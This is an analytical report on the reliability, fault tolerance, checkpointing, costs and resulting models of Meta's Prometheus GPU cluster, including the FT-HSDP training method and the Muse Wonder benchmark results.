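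New hardware designs need testing and repair most. *SIGMA* (2025), a paper on training with newly introduced AI chips, describes frequent disruptions as a basic problem of such hardware. Meta's poor start was at least partly due to NVIDIA's hardware. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, August 2025) listed the GB200's unreliability and downtime from its backplane among its topics. By July 2026, SemiAnalysis was crediting NVIDIA with a great deal of work on fixing the backplane. Meta's own tests and repairs account for only part of the 99% cut, because the hardware was improving for every buyer.

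### How can a firmware update do harm?

Firmware is the low-level software inside a device such as a GPU, drive or network card. Lee and colleagues say that firmware fixes helped raise the MTBI by about 15% after the Muse Wonder runs, from 47,000 to more than 54,000 GPU-hours. For a job on 100,000 GPUs, that means about 44 interruptions a day instead of 51. Firmware fixes are convenient because Meta can install them on every machine without sending a technician.

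For the same reason, a bad update can spread a new fault to the whole cluster. Meta (2024) counted 50 components that it updates on its AI machines and more than 30 kinds of maintenance operation. Any of the 50 components can work on its own but fail when combined with another.

In *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back*, Vashishtha (2026) describes a firmware update to a large AI cluster at an unnamed company. The update lowered each chip's power limit to keep a full rack within its power budget. It passed every component test but made training steps 5% slower. The firmware team had expected the slowdown but hadn't told the people responsible for performance. Going back to the previous version took three days.

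Even a successful update can interrupt training, because many devices have to restart to install it. During 54 days of Llama 3 training, Meta stopped the job 47 times for planned work, including firmware upgrades.

### Why send an update out in stages?

A staged rollout limits the damage from a bad update. Suppose an update disables 2% of the GPUs that receive it. Engineers would lose 2,000 GPUs if they sent it to 100,000 at once, but if they started with 1,000, they would lose only 20 and could stop the rollout.

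Vashishtha's team first tests each release for a few days on separate machines under heavy load. It also installs and removes the release 20 times over four days, because an update that engineers can't safely undo is much more dangerous. The release then goes out over two weeks, with the largest groups of machines last. Software stops the rollout if too many machines fail to restart cleanly.

The halt can be a false alarm. One of Vashishtha's rollouts stopped after six days, but the machines that failed to restart had been stuck for hours before the update reached them. The engineers changed the check to ignore machines that were unhealthy beforehand. Otherwise, the check could halt a rollout because of the fault the rollout was meant to fix.

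A small first stage can't detect every problem, either. With a mean time between interruptions of 47,000 GPU-hours, 1,000 GPUs have an interruption about every two days. If an update raised the interruption rate by 15%, engineers would need months to distinguish the change from chance. They can therefore use the first stage to catch machines that won't start, but subtler faults may appear only after most of the cluster has the update.

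A slow rollout also has drawbacks. If Meta installed the fixes that raised its MTBI to 54,000 at an even pace over two weeks, a job on 100,000 GPUs would have about 46 more interruptions than if every GPU had received them on the first day. The job would also run on a mixture of versions during those two weeks, which makes faults harder to diagnose. Meta found that keeping the machines in a cluster consistent was very important for debugging. A sensible compromise is to test for longer before the release, then move quickly once the first groups look healthy.

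### Are the new machines more reliable than the old ones?

Per GPU, Prometheus has roughly regained the reliability of Meta's Llama 3 run but not clearly passed it. That run used 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours:

$$\frac{16{,}384 \times 54 \times 24}{419} \approx 50{,}700\ \text{GPU-hours}$$

If we include the 47 planned stops, the figure falls to 45,600. The Muse Wonder runs, at 47,000, lie between the two.

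Meta had fewer interruptions for its size in the later job on about 32,000 GPUs than in Llama 3's training. The later job had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. Meta's H100 servers hold eight GPUs each, so that is 2.3 a day per 8,000 GPUs, which nearly meets Meta's goal for Prometheus.

| Training job | GPUs | MTBI (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, an early Meta language model | 992 A100s | 13,600 |
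| Llama 3, unexpected interruptions only | 16,384 H100s | 50,700 |
| Later Meta job | About 32,000 | 83,500 |
| Meta's estimate for larger jobs | 100,000 | 30,000 |
| Muse Wonder on Prometheus | Not stated | 47,000 |
| Prometheus since then | Not stated | Over 54,000 |

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that OPT-175B's training run restarted more than 105 times in 60 days. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes.

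That estimate is surprisingly low, at little more than a third of the figure for 32,000 GPUs. If larger jobs differed only in having more machines, the MTBI in GPU-hours would stay the same. Larger jobs may expose software faults that smaller ones don't, or Meta may have had less time to remove unreliable machines. The Muse Wonder jobs' 47,000 GPU-hours would be clearly better than Meta's earlier figure for the same size if they used around 100,000 GPUs, but worse if they used 32,000.

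Differences in counting could also change the comparison with Llama 3. If Meta includes idle spares in its GPU-hours, the MTBI for the working GPUs would be about 42,000 GPU-hours, lower than Llama 3's by either count. If Meta leaves out faults that stop only one of several replicas, Prometheus would look more reliable by comparison, because every fault in the Llama 3 run stopped the whole job.

The newer GPUs look better if we measure reliability by the amount of training done between interruptions. Meta expected a GB200 to do 2.4 times as much pre-training work as an H100. At that rate, 47,000 GPU-hours on Prometheus do as much work as 113,000 on H100s. That is more than twice what the Llama 3 run did between unexpected interruptions, and about a third more than the later H100 job did.

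This is the fairer measure for anyone who wants to train a given model, because a faster GPU finishes the work in fewer hours and so has less time to fail. But Meta is using the extra speed to train larger models on more GPUs, so its engineers still face more interruptions a day. At today's MTBI, a job running on a million GPUs would stop about every three minutes. If MTBI reached the goal of 100,000 GPU-hours, the job would stop every six minutes, which is still less than the ten minutes Salpekar and colleagues needed to restart a synchronous job a tenth of that size.

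## How does a run continue after a GPU fails, and how much work is lost?

After a GPU fails in an ordinary synchronous job, the software must detect the fault, replace the GPU, reload a checkpoint and repeat the steps run since that checkpoint. Meta shortens this process with frequent checkpoints and spare GPUs, and has developed a way for most of a job to continue while one part restarts. Lee and colleagues report that Muse Wonder's goodput, the share of a run's time spent on training progress that is kept, was over 85% in pre-training and over 90% in reinforcement learning.

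### From the fault to the first new step

Salpekar and colleagues treat a GPU as failed once it has been silent for 60 seconds, three times the length of a normal step. A shorter limit would save time, but the software might then treat a slow step as a failure.

Next, the job needs a replacement. Returning all its GPUs to Meta's internal cloud and requesting a new set can take five minutes. Keeping a few GPUs on standby avoids most of that delay.

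All the GPUs then have to reconnect. This took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds on 98,000, even with Meta's own communication library. Larger jobs are therefore interrupted for longer as well as more often.

Each server also restarts the training software, checks its hardware and loads the checkpoint, which takes about the same time however many GPUs the job uses. The first training step is slow because the software has to compile code and fetch the next batches of data. Altogether, a restart takes up to ten minutes on 100,000 GPUs. Then the job has to repeat the lost steps. If the last checkpoint was four minutes old when the GPU failed, the job repeats twelve steps of 20 seconds each.

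### How often should a job save its state?

Saving more often means repeating fewer steps after a failure, but each save can make the GPUs pause. If a save takes *T*<sub>s</sub> seconds, the job saves every *T* seconds and failures come every *T*<sub>f</sub> seconds on average, the share of time lost is roughly

$$\frac{T_s}{T} + \frac{T}{2T_f}$$

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the time spent repeating steps, since a failure strikes halfway between two checkpoints on average. The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives the standard rule:

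$$T = \sqrt{2\,T_s\,T_f}$$

*SPARe* credits this rule to papers by Young in 1974 and Daly in 2006. A job on 32,768 GPUs with Muse Wonder's MTBI of 47,000 GPU-hours would be interrupted every 86 minutes on average. If each save paused training for 10 seconds, the best interval between saves would be about 5.4 minutes.

| Time between saves | Lost to saving | Lost to repeated steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
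| 2 minutes | 8.3% | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| 5.4 minutes | 3.1% | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| 15 minutes | 1.1% | 8.7% | 9.8% |
| 30 minutes | 0.6% | 17.4% | 18.0% |

*SPARe* also gives a longer formula that includes restart time. With a six-minute restart, the best interval in this example rises only to 5.7 minutes, so the simple rule is good enough.

The rule works less well when saves are very quick. *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026) models a Meta cluster of about 74,000 GPUs where a save pauses training for only 50 milliseconds. At the assumed failure rates, a job on the cluster would be interrupted about every 35 minutes, and the rule gives a save interval of 14.5 seconds. That is shorter than one training step, so the job should save after every step.

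The researchers instead assume a save every 250 seconds, probably because 50 milliseconds covers only the pause. The data still has to travel to storage while training continues, which uses memory and network capacity that the formula doesn't include.

### Where do the checkpoints go?

ServerNews reports that Meta saves checkpoints to a storage system with several layers. Checkpoints in the fastest layers are the most easily lost, so a job also needs slower, safer layers.

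*Gemini*, a paper on an earlier training system unrelated to Google's models of that name, explains why it is appealing to keep checkpoints in the servers' own memory. Thousands of servers together can read and write far more data per second than remote storage can. But a checkpoint in a server's memory may disappear when that server fails, and checkpoint traffic can slow training if both use the same network. The system deals with these problems by choosing carefully which servers hold copies and by scheduling checkpoint traffic around the training traffic.

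Salpekar and colleagues use both memory and remote storage to recover from failures. Every 100 steps, or about 33 minutes, the job writes a full checkpoint to remote storage, so the whole job can restart from there. Only one replica has to write the model, because all the replicas hold the same one. After every step, the job also writes a small file that records how far each GPU has got through the training data. If only one replica fails, its replacement GPUs copy the latest state from the memory of healthy servers. The copying doesn't use the back-end network, so it doesn't delay training traffic.

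Restarts put a heavy load on remote storage because thousands of GPUs request the same data at once. In July, Meta (2026) described how it had rebuilt its main storage service for AI. The old service looked up a file's location in several indexes in turn, some in other regions, which could take hundreds of milliseconds. An intermediate server then fetched the data and passed it on.

The new service needs only one lookup for each chunk of data, and the GPU's server reads the data directly from the storage machines. Removing the intermediate servers also saves electricity, which Meta would rather use for GPUs. Meta now installs this storage in every region where it has AI clusters.

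Three faster layers of storage sit between the GPUs and the permanent copy on hard disks: spare memory in the GPU servers, flash drives in the same servers, and a shared pool of flash storage in the region. The spare memory alone handles 80% of requests on average, so if 10,000 GPUs request the same part of a model after a restart, only about 2,000 requests go on to flash or disk. When a storage machine is slow to respond, the software sends a second request elsewhere and uses whichever response arrives first.

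When a checkpoint is saved, many servers send data at the same moment and clog the network. The software now sends less at once when it detects congestion. Meta says the rebuilt service can supply data to AI jobs without making GPUs wait, but lists checkpoints without stalls at larger scale as future work. Meta is moving its training jobs to the new service gradually, so the Muse Wonder runs may have used the older system for some of their data.

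Other researchers are trying to reduce the overhead of checkpointing. *Sparse Checkpointing for Fast and Reliable MoE Training* (2026) reports a method for mixture-of-experts models that reduces the overhead of saving by up to four times and that of recovery by up to 31 times. In its tests, jobs spent at least 94% of their time on useful work even with a failure every ten minutes. The models had at most 64 experts, and the gains could differ for larger models.

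### Why do eight of every 72 GPUs sit idle?

Each 72-GPU system in Prometheus uses 64 GPUs for training and keeps eight as hot spares. ServerNews, following The Register, reports that more than 11% of the cluster's GPUs either have failed or are on standby to replace others that fail. The Register's headline put the number of idle GPUs in the tens of thousands.

That number is plausible. Epoch AI's August estimate corresponds to about 213,000 GPUs. If eight in every 72 were spares, there would be about 23,700 spares, which would have cost $1.4 billion at Cleanview's price of $60,000 each. If Meta reaches a million GPUs with the same arrangement, 111,000 will be spares.

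Meta keeps the spares because a single failure could otherwise interrupt training on the whole system. A job spreads its model evenly over the GPUs in an NVLink domain, so it can't continue with 71 of them. Without a spare in the same domain, Meta would have to replace the whole system, and the healthy GPUs would sit idle until technicians fixed the broken part. With a spare, the software can move the work to a GPU that has the same fast connections. The job still has to go back to a checkpoint, but it restarts sooner.

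The real alternative to these spares is to keep whole systems in reserve. Quirk and colleagues assume that each two-GPU tray fails once every 20,000 hours, that a fault disables the whole system once every 10,000 hours, and that repairs take a day. A system with 36 trays would then break about every 22 days:

$$\frac{1}{\frac{36}{20{,}000} + \frac{1}{10{,}000}} \approx 526\ \text{hours}$$

At that rate, about 11 systems in a group of 256 would be out of service at any moment. To be reasonably sure of having a replacement, Meta would have to keep 22 of the 256 systems, or 8.6%, in reserve. With eight spare GPUs in each system, a system can lose four trays and keep working, so Meta needs only about 1.4% more GPUs in whole spare systems. But the total reserve, including the spares inside each system, is larger, at 12.5%.

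The table shows some of the options. Output is the number of GPUs that would do the same work running at the speed of the smallest groups, without interruptions or spares.

| Working GPUs per group | Spares per group | GPUs in reserve | Share of GPU time spent training | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0 | 8.6% | 68.8% | 59,821 |
| 64 | 8 | 12.5% | 68.5% | 61,134 |
| 32 | 4 | 12.1% | 67.8% | 57,330 |
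| 16 | 2 | 12.0% | 66.0% | 50,307 |

Smaller groups do worse because the model trains more slowly when fewer GPUs share the fast NVLink connections. Keeping eight spare GPUs in each system is only about 2% better than keeping whole systems in reserve. The idle spares draw little power, so Meta can raise the power limit of the other 64 GPUs, which makes them 3.4% faster. Without this speedup, keeping whole systems in reserve would be about 1% better.

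The Register's description is therefore fair, but its criticism overstates the waste. Some reserve is unavoidable at these failure rates, and by this model only about 4% of Meta's GPUs are idle when they could be in use. Electricity also limits the site more than chip supply does, so it makes sense to leave some GPUs idle and use their power elsewhere. The argument would weaken if Meta's GPUs became much more reliable or its technicians repaired them much faster.

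For a job with 32,768 working GPUs, Meta would need 512 systems, or 36,864 GPUs including the eight spares in each system. At the ratio in the study, it would keep about eight more systems in reserve, bringing the total to 37,440 GPUs, of which one in eight would be waiting or under repair.

Better software could reduce the reserve. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) proposes letting a damaged NVLink domain continue with its remaining GPUs. In its simulations, a job that drops a whole replica after each failure needs 90 spare domains to keep training at full size without pausing. The proposed method needs 16, and a second version needs none and loses less than 1% of training speed. However, the method divides the model unevenly, which makes the training software more complicated.

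### Can the rest of the job carry on?

Hot spares shorten an interruption, but every GPU in the job still has to stop. Salpekar and colleagues designed Fault Tolerant Hybrid-Shared Data Parallelism (FT-HSDP) so that only the replica with the fault stops. They tested it on 98,000 H100s in four buildings. The job had 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each, so a failure temporarily removed only a twelfth of the computing power.

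More replicas would make each loss smaller. With 48 replicas, a failure would remove about 2% of the job. But each replica has to hold a complete copy of the model and the other values needed for training, and with fewer GPUs to share them, it would soon run out of memory. The engineers settled on 10 to 20 replicas and moved some of the data to the CPUs' memory, from which a GPU can fetch a gigabyte in about 60 milliseconds.

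Meta had to make gradient averaging work when a replica disappears. In NVIDIA's communication library, the GPUs run the gradient exchange, and the list of participants is normally fixed when the job starts. Changing the list means restarting all the connections, which can take minutes. GPUs are also poorly suited to complicated logic, such as determining whether an error is serious enough to remove a machine.

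In Meta's version, the CPUs make those decisions, while the GPUs still move the data and add up the gradients. Each GPU exchanges gradients in a ring with the GPUs that hold the same part of the model in the other replicas. If one of 12 replicas fails, the CPUs close the old connections and set up rings of 11. In tests with messages of 256 megabytes to a gigabyte, Meta's version was between 7% slower and 3% faster than NVIDIA's. It used two of an H100's 132 processing units, while NVIDIA's used four.

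If a failure occurs in the middle of an exchange, some GPUs may have received all the gradients for the step while others have not. A leader GPU in each replica checks whether all the others have finished. If so, the replica updates its model and moves on. Otherwise, all the GPUs in the replica discard their gradients and repeat the step. Some replicas may therefore end up a step behind the others.

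### How does a replica catch up?

A replica that restarts or falls behind has to rejoin while the others keep training. If it loads the state from step 99 while they train step 100, it is out of date by the time it finishes loading. In many other systems, the healthy machines would have to slow down or wait.

Meta avoids this by letting the returning replica contribute a gradient of zero. Suppose there are four replicas. Three are about to train step 100, and the fourth has fallen back to step 96. The fourth rejoins as follows:

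1. All four report their next step. The three at step 100 have the highest number, so they count as healthy and start training.
2. The fourth copies the state from the end of step 99 from the memory of the healthy replicas.
3. At the end of step 100, the three healthy replicas send their gradients, and the fourth sends zeros.
4. Adding zeros doesn't change the sum. All four apply the same update to the same model, so they are identical again and train step 101 together.

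If the healthy replicas calculate corrections of 0.2, 0.4 and −0.1 for one parameter, the sum is 0.5 with or without the zero from the fourth. The fourth replica has done none of the work for step 100, but it ends up with the same model as the others. It then continues through its own training data from the point where it failed, so the job doesn't skip or repeat any data.

The engineers could rarely use 100,000 GPUs for debugging, so they simulated a job of that size on CPUs. In the simulation, agreeing on which replicas were healthy took nine seconds, almost half the length of a training step. They cut this to 0.7 seconds before the GPUs were available, and it later took the same time on the real cluster.

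### How much time does it save?

Salpekar and colleagues report that their system reduces the complete stop after a failure from ten minutes to three, and raises effective training time from 44% to 80%. Both percentages assume a failure every 18 minutes. In an ordinary job, ten of those minutes go to the restart, which leaves eight for training. With the new system, the whole job stops for three minutes and 11 of the 12 replicas train for the other seven:

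$$\frac{8 + 7 \times \frac{11}{12}}{18} \approx 80\%$$

(The equation in the paper has 11/18 instead of 11/12, which would give only 68%. The text and the result of 80% both fit 11/12.)

When the engineers shut down a replica, the others took about three minutes to detect the failure, rearrange themselves and repeat the step. They lost another 100 seconds when the replica returned, bringing the measured total to 4 minutes and 40 seconds. A bug caused 45 seconds of this delay, and the software that smooths out swings in power use caused another 45 when it reacted to all the GPUs stopping at once.

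Without those two delays, the total would be 3 minutes and 10 seconds. The engineers had found a fix for each but had not repeated the full-size test, so the 80% figure is a projection. Based on the stops they measured, it would be about 72%.

The 44% for ordinary training is too high, though, because it doesn't subtract the time spent repeating lost steps. If the job saved a checkpoint only every 33 minutes and failed every 18, it would often fail again before reaching the next checkpoint. It would have to save much more often, and some of its eight minutes of training between failures would still go to repeated work. The new system is clearly better at this size, even with its measured times.

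### Does the model learn less?

While a replica is missing, each update uses less data, so the gradient is slightly less reliable. A job that loses and regains replicas many times a day might produce a worse model.

Salpekar and colleagues tested this on 256 H100s. They trained mixture-of-experts models that use 3 billion parameters at a time on 500 billion tokens, and shut down up to three replicas at once. In the harshest tests, replicas were missing for 8,000 of every 11,000 steps. They then compared the models with ones trained without failures, using the training error and four sets of questions on coding, reasoning, mathematics and general text.

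There was no distinguishable difference in the overall results. The error fluctuated more while replicas were missing, especially when three were gone, but it returned to normal. Making each update smaller while there was less data reduced the fluctuations. The best method was to multiply the usual update size by the square root of the share of replicas still running. With 11 of 12 replicas running, each update is about 4% smaller.

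The models were tiny compared with the one in the full-size test, which had several trillion parameters, and small tests can miss problems that appear at large scale. Training progressed as expected in the full-size test, but the test was too short to show whether such problems occur. However, the small tests were harsher than normal operation. In a real job with a failure every 18 minutes, one replica in 12 would be missing less than half of the time. Serious harm to the model therefore seems unlikely.

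### Did Muse Wonder use this system?

Muse Wonder probably trained with FT-HSDP or a system very like it. According to ServerNews, Meta's October post on protecting the training of its Muse models describes several copies of the model running at once. When one fails, the others repeat the current step and continue, and the job slows down only briefly. This closely matches FT-HSDP, including the repeated step. Ahmed Sharif, an engineer, is an author of both the post and the FT-HSDP paper.

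Meta described fault-tolerant training at @Scale, its series of engineering conferences, as an experiment when Llama 4 was being trained on 100,000 GPUs. The Muse models came later, so the method had time to mature. But the published tests used H100s, and Meta may have changed the software considerably for Prometheus.

The goodput figures are also consistent with Meta having used the new system, if the runs were large. On 100,000 GPUs, with an interruption every 28 minutes, ordinary ten-minute restarts would limit effective training time to about 65%, while the new system would allow about 87%. Meta reports over 85%. However, a job on fewer than about 42,000 GPUs could also reach 85% with ordinary restarts, so the figure alone doesn't prove that Meta used the new system.

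### Would it work on a million GPUs?

Fault-tolerant training, at least in its published form, would not be enough for the million GPUs that Meta plans. Each interruption stops the job for about three minutes, so at Muse Wonder's MTBI, the next would usually come before the job had recovered. Even with the six minutes between interruptions that Meta is aiming for, the job could lose no more than 54 seconds to each one to keep goodput at 85%, which is less than the 60 seconds the system now waits before it treats a GPU as failed.

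Meta's fault-tracing tool, which takes less than five seconds per analysis, could save some of that time. Salpekar and colleagues plan to connect the two.

*SPARe* proposes the more drastic step of having each group of GPUs also hold some of the data assigned to other groups, so that if one group fails, the others can calculate the missing gradient. The job needs a full restart only when every group holding a particular piece of data has failed. In simulations of up to 600,000 GPUs, this cut training time by 40% to 50% compared with a method in which every group always does all of its duplicate work.

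But the GPUs still had to do two to three times as much calculation as in a job without failures. This extra work makes sense only if restarts would otherwise take up more than half of the time, and Meta would do much better to make interruptions rarer and shorter first.

### What does 85% goodput mean?

A run that takes 100 hours, including ten stopped and five repeating lost steps, has a goodput of 85%. *Revisiting reliability in large scale machine learning research clusters*, a study of Meta's older clusters, uses a similar measure but describes what counts as productive time as "open to interpretation". Lee and colleagues write that slow servers, like failed ones, can lower a job's goodput, so Meta's figure probably includes some time lost to slow servers.

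How much time a job can lose to each interruption depends on its size, which Meta has not given for Muse Wonder. At 85% productive time, a job on 32,768 GPUs that is interrupted every 86 minutes can lose about 13 minutes per interruption. A job on 100,000 GPUs can lose only about four.

Quirk and colleagues assume that each fault takes up about nine minutes: one to detect it, six to restart and an average of about two to repeat steps. On 32,768 GPUs, that would leave goodput at 89%. An older Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs was interrupted less often and reached between 95% and 97%. Muse Wonder's lower figure therefore suggests a larger job or a stricter definition of useful time.

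Reinforcement learning probably has higher goodput because fewer of its GPUs have to work in lockstep. If a GPU that generates attempts fails, the job loses only the attempts in progress on that GPU and any others working with it. Suppose a job uses 40,000 GPUs to generate attempts and 10,000 to update the model. If all of them fail equally often, only one in five failures hits the 10,000 that have to stop together. Restarting that group is also faster than restarting the whole job because it has fewer GPUs.

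### Do the idle spares count?

Meta's goodput figures almost certainly leave out the hot spares. If eight of every 72 GPUs are always idle, at most 88.9% can be training at any moment, but Meta reports goodput of over 90% for reinforcement learning. That figure would be impossible if idle spares counted as lost time, unless those runs used fewer spares. Lee and colleagues also describe goodput as a property of a job, and a spare does no work for the job until it replaces another GPU.

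Counting the spares gives a lower figure. If 12.5% of GPUs are in reserve, the working GPUs make up 87.5% of the total, and 85% of their time is useful:

$$0.875 \times 0.85 \approx 74\%$$

About a quarter of the GPU time that Meta has paid for would therefore produce no lasting progress in pre-training. Quirk and colleagues' share of 68.5% is so much lower than Meta's 85% partly because they count idle spares. Meta's measure is more useful to researchers who want to know when a run will finish, and Quirk and colleagues' measure is more useful to anyone deciding how many GPUs to buy.

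### How hard do the chips work?

Goodput also doesn't measure how much of each chip's arithmetic speed the job uses. In the full-size test by Salpekar and colleagues, each H100 performed about 450 trillion operations a second when nothing was wrong, which is 23% of its peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic or 45% of its peak for the more precise 16-bit arithmetic. The time the GPUs spent waiting within each step would still count as useful, because the model was making progress.

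If engineers made each training step twice as fast, the chips would do twice as much useful arithmetic per second, but goodput would stay about the same because a ten-minute stop would still last ten minutes.

We can estimate the share of the cluster's peak computing capacity that goes into training Meta keeps by multiplying these measures together. If Prometheus ran its chips at 45% of peak speed, as the H100s did by the 16-bit measure, with 85% goodput and 12.5% of its GPUs in reserve, the share would be about a third. The 45% comes from older chips, so the true share for Prometheus could be noticeably higher or lower.

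## What has Meta got for the money?

Meta has a working cluster and two new models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost so far at $17.8 billion. In independent tests, the models rank behind the best from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Prometheus is only a small part of Meta's AI spending, so investors' returns depend far more on the rest.

### What does the cost estimate cover?

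Epoch AI projects that the cost will reach $38.7 billion in 2028, when it expects the site to pass a gigawatt of IT power. Every cost on its timeline works out at about $38 million per megawatt, so Epoch AI seems to multiply its power estimates by a fixed price. Any error in the power estimate therefore carries over to the cost. With the usual margin of error, a factor of 1.4 either way, the $17.8 billion estimate could be from $12.7 billion to $25 billion, even if the price per megawatt is right. The five older buildings that Epoch AI removed from its records would add about $5.7 billion.

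At 2.2 kilowatts per GPU, $38 million per megawatt is about $83,000 per GPU. Cleanview puts the price of a GPU at $60,000, which would leave $23,000 per GPU for other costs such as the network, cooling and building. The estimate therefore depends mostly on what Meta pays for chips, and a buyer this large may well get a discount.

The capital cost excludes running costs such as electricity, repairs and staff. Electricity is a small expense compared with the capital cost. If the site runs at 70% of capacity and Meta pays $60 per megawatt-hour, the annual bill is about $225 million. If Meta replaces the equipment after five years, the capital cost averages $3.6 billion a year, 16 times as much.

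Meta also doesn't pay the whole capital cost itself, because other companies own some of the buildings and the gas plants. Meta pays for those through rent and power charges. Some of the rent may still appear in its capital spending, because Meta counts principal payments on finance leases as capital spending (Meta, 2026).

### How much is Meta spending altogether?

Meta expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). That is nearly double the $72.2 billion it spent in 2025. It spent $34.9 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, it spends the estimated cost of Prometheus to date in less than seven weeks.

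This spending has used up Meta's free cash flow, the cash left from its operations after capital spending. It fell from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $2.1 billion a year later. Cash from operations, calculated by adding capital spending back, rose from $30 billion to about $33 billion, but capital spending rose by 80%.

Meta (2026) also reported that operating income had fallen by 37%, to $13 billion, mainly because of a charge unrelated to AI: about $10 billion for a settlement with state attorneys general over the safety of teenagers. Without the charge, operating income would have risen to $22.9 billion, but the operating margin would still have fallen from 40% to 35%. In January, Meta (2026) had forecast that infrastructure costs, including cloud rental and depreciation, would account for most of the year's growth in expenses. Depreciation spreads the price of equipment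 over the years Meta uses it, so this year's purchases will reduce profits for several years.

### Which models did Meta train on Prometheus?

The clearest statement is in Meta's launch post of October 12, *Muse Wonder* (2026), which says that Meta trained Muse Wonder and its stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, at Prometheus. Lee and colleagues write more broadly that the first phase trained "our Muse foundational models", but they name only the Wonder models.

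Meta released Muse Spark, the first Muse model, on April 8, 2026 (VibeCodeHQ, *Meta Ships Muse Spark, the First Model From Alexandr Wang's Superintelligence Lab*, 2026). By September 2, it had reached version 1.3, the fourth Spark release in five months (24/7 Wall St., *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall*, 2026). Meta also released Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion parameters, and Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token.

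| Model | Release | How people can get it | Trained on Prometheus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Meta's paid interface for developers | Unclear |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Free download | Unclear |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | Meta's paid interface | Unclear |
| Muse Wonder | October 2026 | Meta's paid interface, Muse Code | Yes |
| Muse Wonder Full | October 2026 | Muse Code subscription | Yes |
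| Muse Spark Open | By November 2026 | Free download | Unclear |
| Muse Ember | By November 2026 | Meta's paid interface, Muse Code | Unclear |

The timing would have allowed Meta to train Spark on Prometheus. Epoch AI estimates that by January 2026, three months before the first Spark release, the site already had much more computing power than Meta's older cluster of 129,000 H100s. But Meta says Spark needed far less computing than Llama 4, so either cluster would have been large enough. The same is true of Spark Open, so the phrase "our Muse foundational models" is the only real evidence that either model was trained on Prometheus.

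### Who can use them?

Meta's earlier Llama models were open-weight, so anyone could download the parameters and run the models on their own computers. Muse Wonder is closed, and developers pay $4 per million input tokens to send requests to Meta's servers (Chen, 2026, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*). Wonder Full is available only to subscribers of Muse Code, Meta's coding product. Meta plans to bring Muse Wonder to its Muse app, starting with paying users.

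Meta still offers some open models. LLM Reference's *Muse Models by AI at Meta* lists Glimmer and Spark Open as open-weight. Meta now appears to give away weaker models and charge for its strongest, which makes sense if it has to recover the cost of training them. A company can run Llama for its customers without paying Meta for each request, but every request to Muse Wonder goes through Meta.

### How good is Muse Wonder?

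Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, introduced the fifth version of its Intelligence Index on October 27. The index combines nine tests and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. The table shows some of the scores, with the models run at their highest or near-highest settings. The figures for Meta's models come from *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

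| Model | Developer | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 55 | $1.27 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 50 | Not given |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 46 | Not given |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 44 | $6.95 |
| Muse Ember | Meta | 36 | $0.14 |

Muse Wonder is 14 points behind the leader, and GPT-6.1 Sol scores 11 points more for less than a fifth of the cost. Wonder Full does better and leads one of the nine tests, GDP.pdf, with 33%. But models from Anthropic and OpenAI hold the top five places in the index and Gemini is next at 50, so Wonder Full's overall score can't be higher than 50.

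Two weeks earlier, Wonder Full scored 56 on the previous version of the index, according to Chen, three points ahead of GPT-6 Astra and two behind Claude Opus 5.5. On the new version, it is at least seven points behind Astra.

One possible reason is that Meta had tuned its models to well-known tests. Private questions or withheld answers now account for 60% of the index, which makes such tuning harder. 华尔街见闻's *亚历山大王首次自曝*, a Chinese report, describes users complaining about such tuning after the launch. One had asked for an animated lava lamp and got a red cylinder. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, replied that the company had prioritized usefulness in real tasks over showy demonstrations.

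The new index also gives more weight to difficult science, while Meta concentrated on agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping or office work for a user. Meta wasn't the only developer to lose ground. The best open-weight model was three points behind the leader on the old index and is 12 behind on the new one. Tuning may explain part of Wonder Full's drop, but the change of subjects could explain much of it.

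Price and support are also weaknesses for business customers, according to LeMagIT's *Muse Wonder et Wonder Full* (2026). Meta's smaller Muse Ember may be more valuable commercially. It matches Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at a third of the cost per task, and scores only eight points below Muse Wonder at a fiftieth of the cost. The lower cost is likely to matter more than the eight points to a company that wants to offer an assistant to billions of people.

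### Did the cluster make the model good?

Lee and colleagues write that the infrastructure "has made it all possible". This is true in that Meta needed computing infrastructure to train Muse Wonder, but we can't tell from it how much of the model's quality comes from the cluster.

Meta's best evidence that Prometheus helped is a comparison between Muse Spark 1.3 and Wonder Full. Its researchers tested both models on the kinds of tasks they had been trained for and on unfamiliar ones. Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than Spark's results would predict for a model with its score on the familiar ones. Meta attributes this to "larger, stronger base models", meaning the models as they are after pre-training. Larger models need more computing power, so the result fits Meta's claim. But "stronger" could also refer to better data or methods, and Meta chose the tasks itself.

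Much else had changed since Llama 4. According to *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026), Zuckerberg was unhappy with Llama 4 and asked Wang for advice in April 2025. Wang recommended a small team of very good researchers and a willingness to start from scratch. Zuckerberg hired him to lead the new team, and Meta says it rebuilt its AI work from the ground up over the following 14 months. Zuckerberg also told the podcast Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Muse Wonder*, that Meta's huge supply of images and video was "very helpful" for training.

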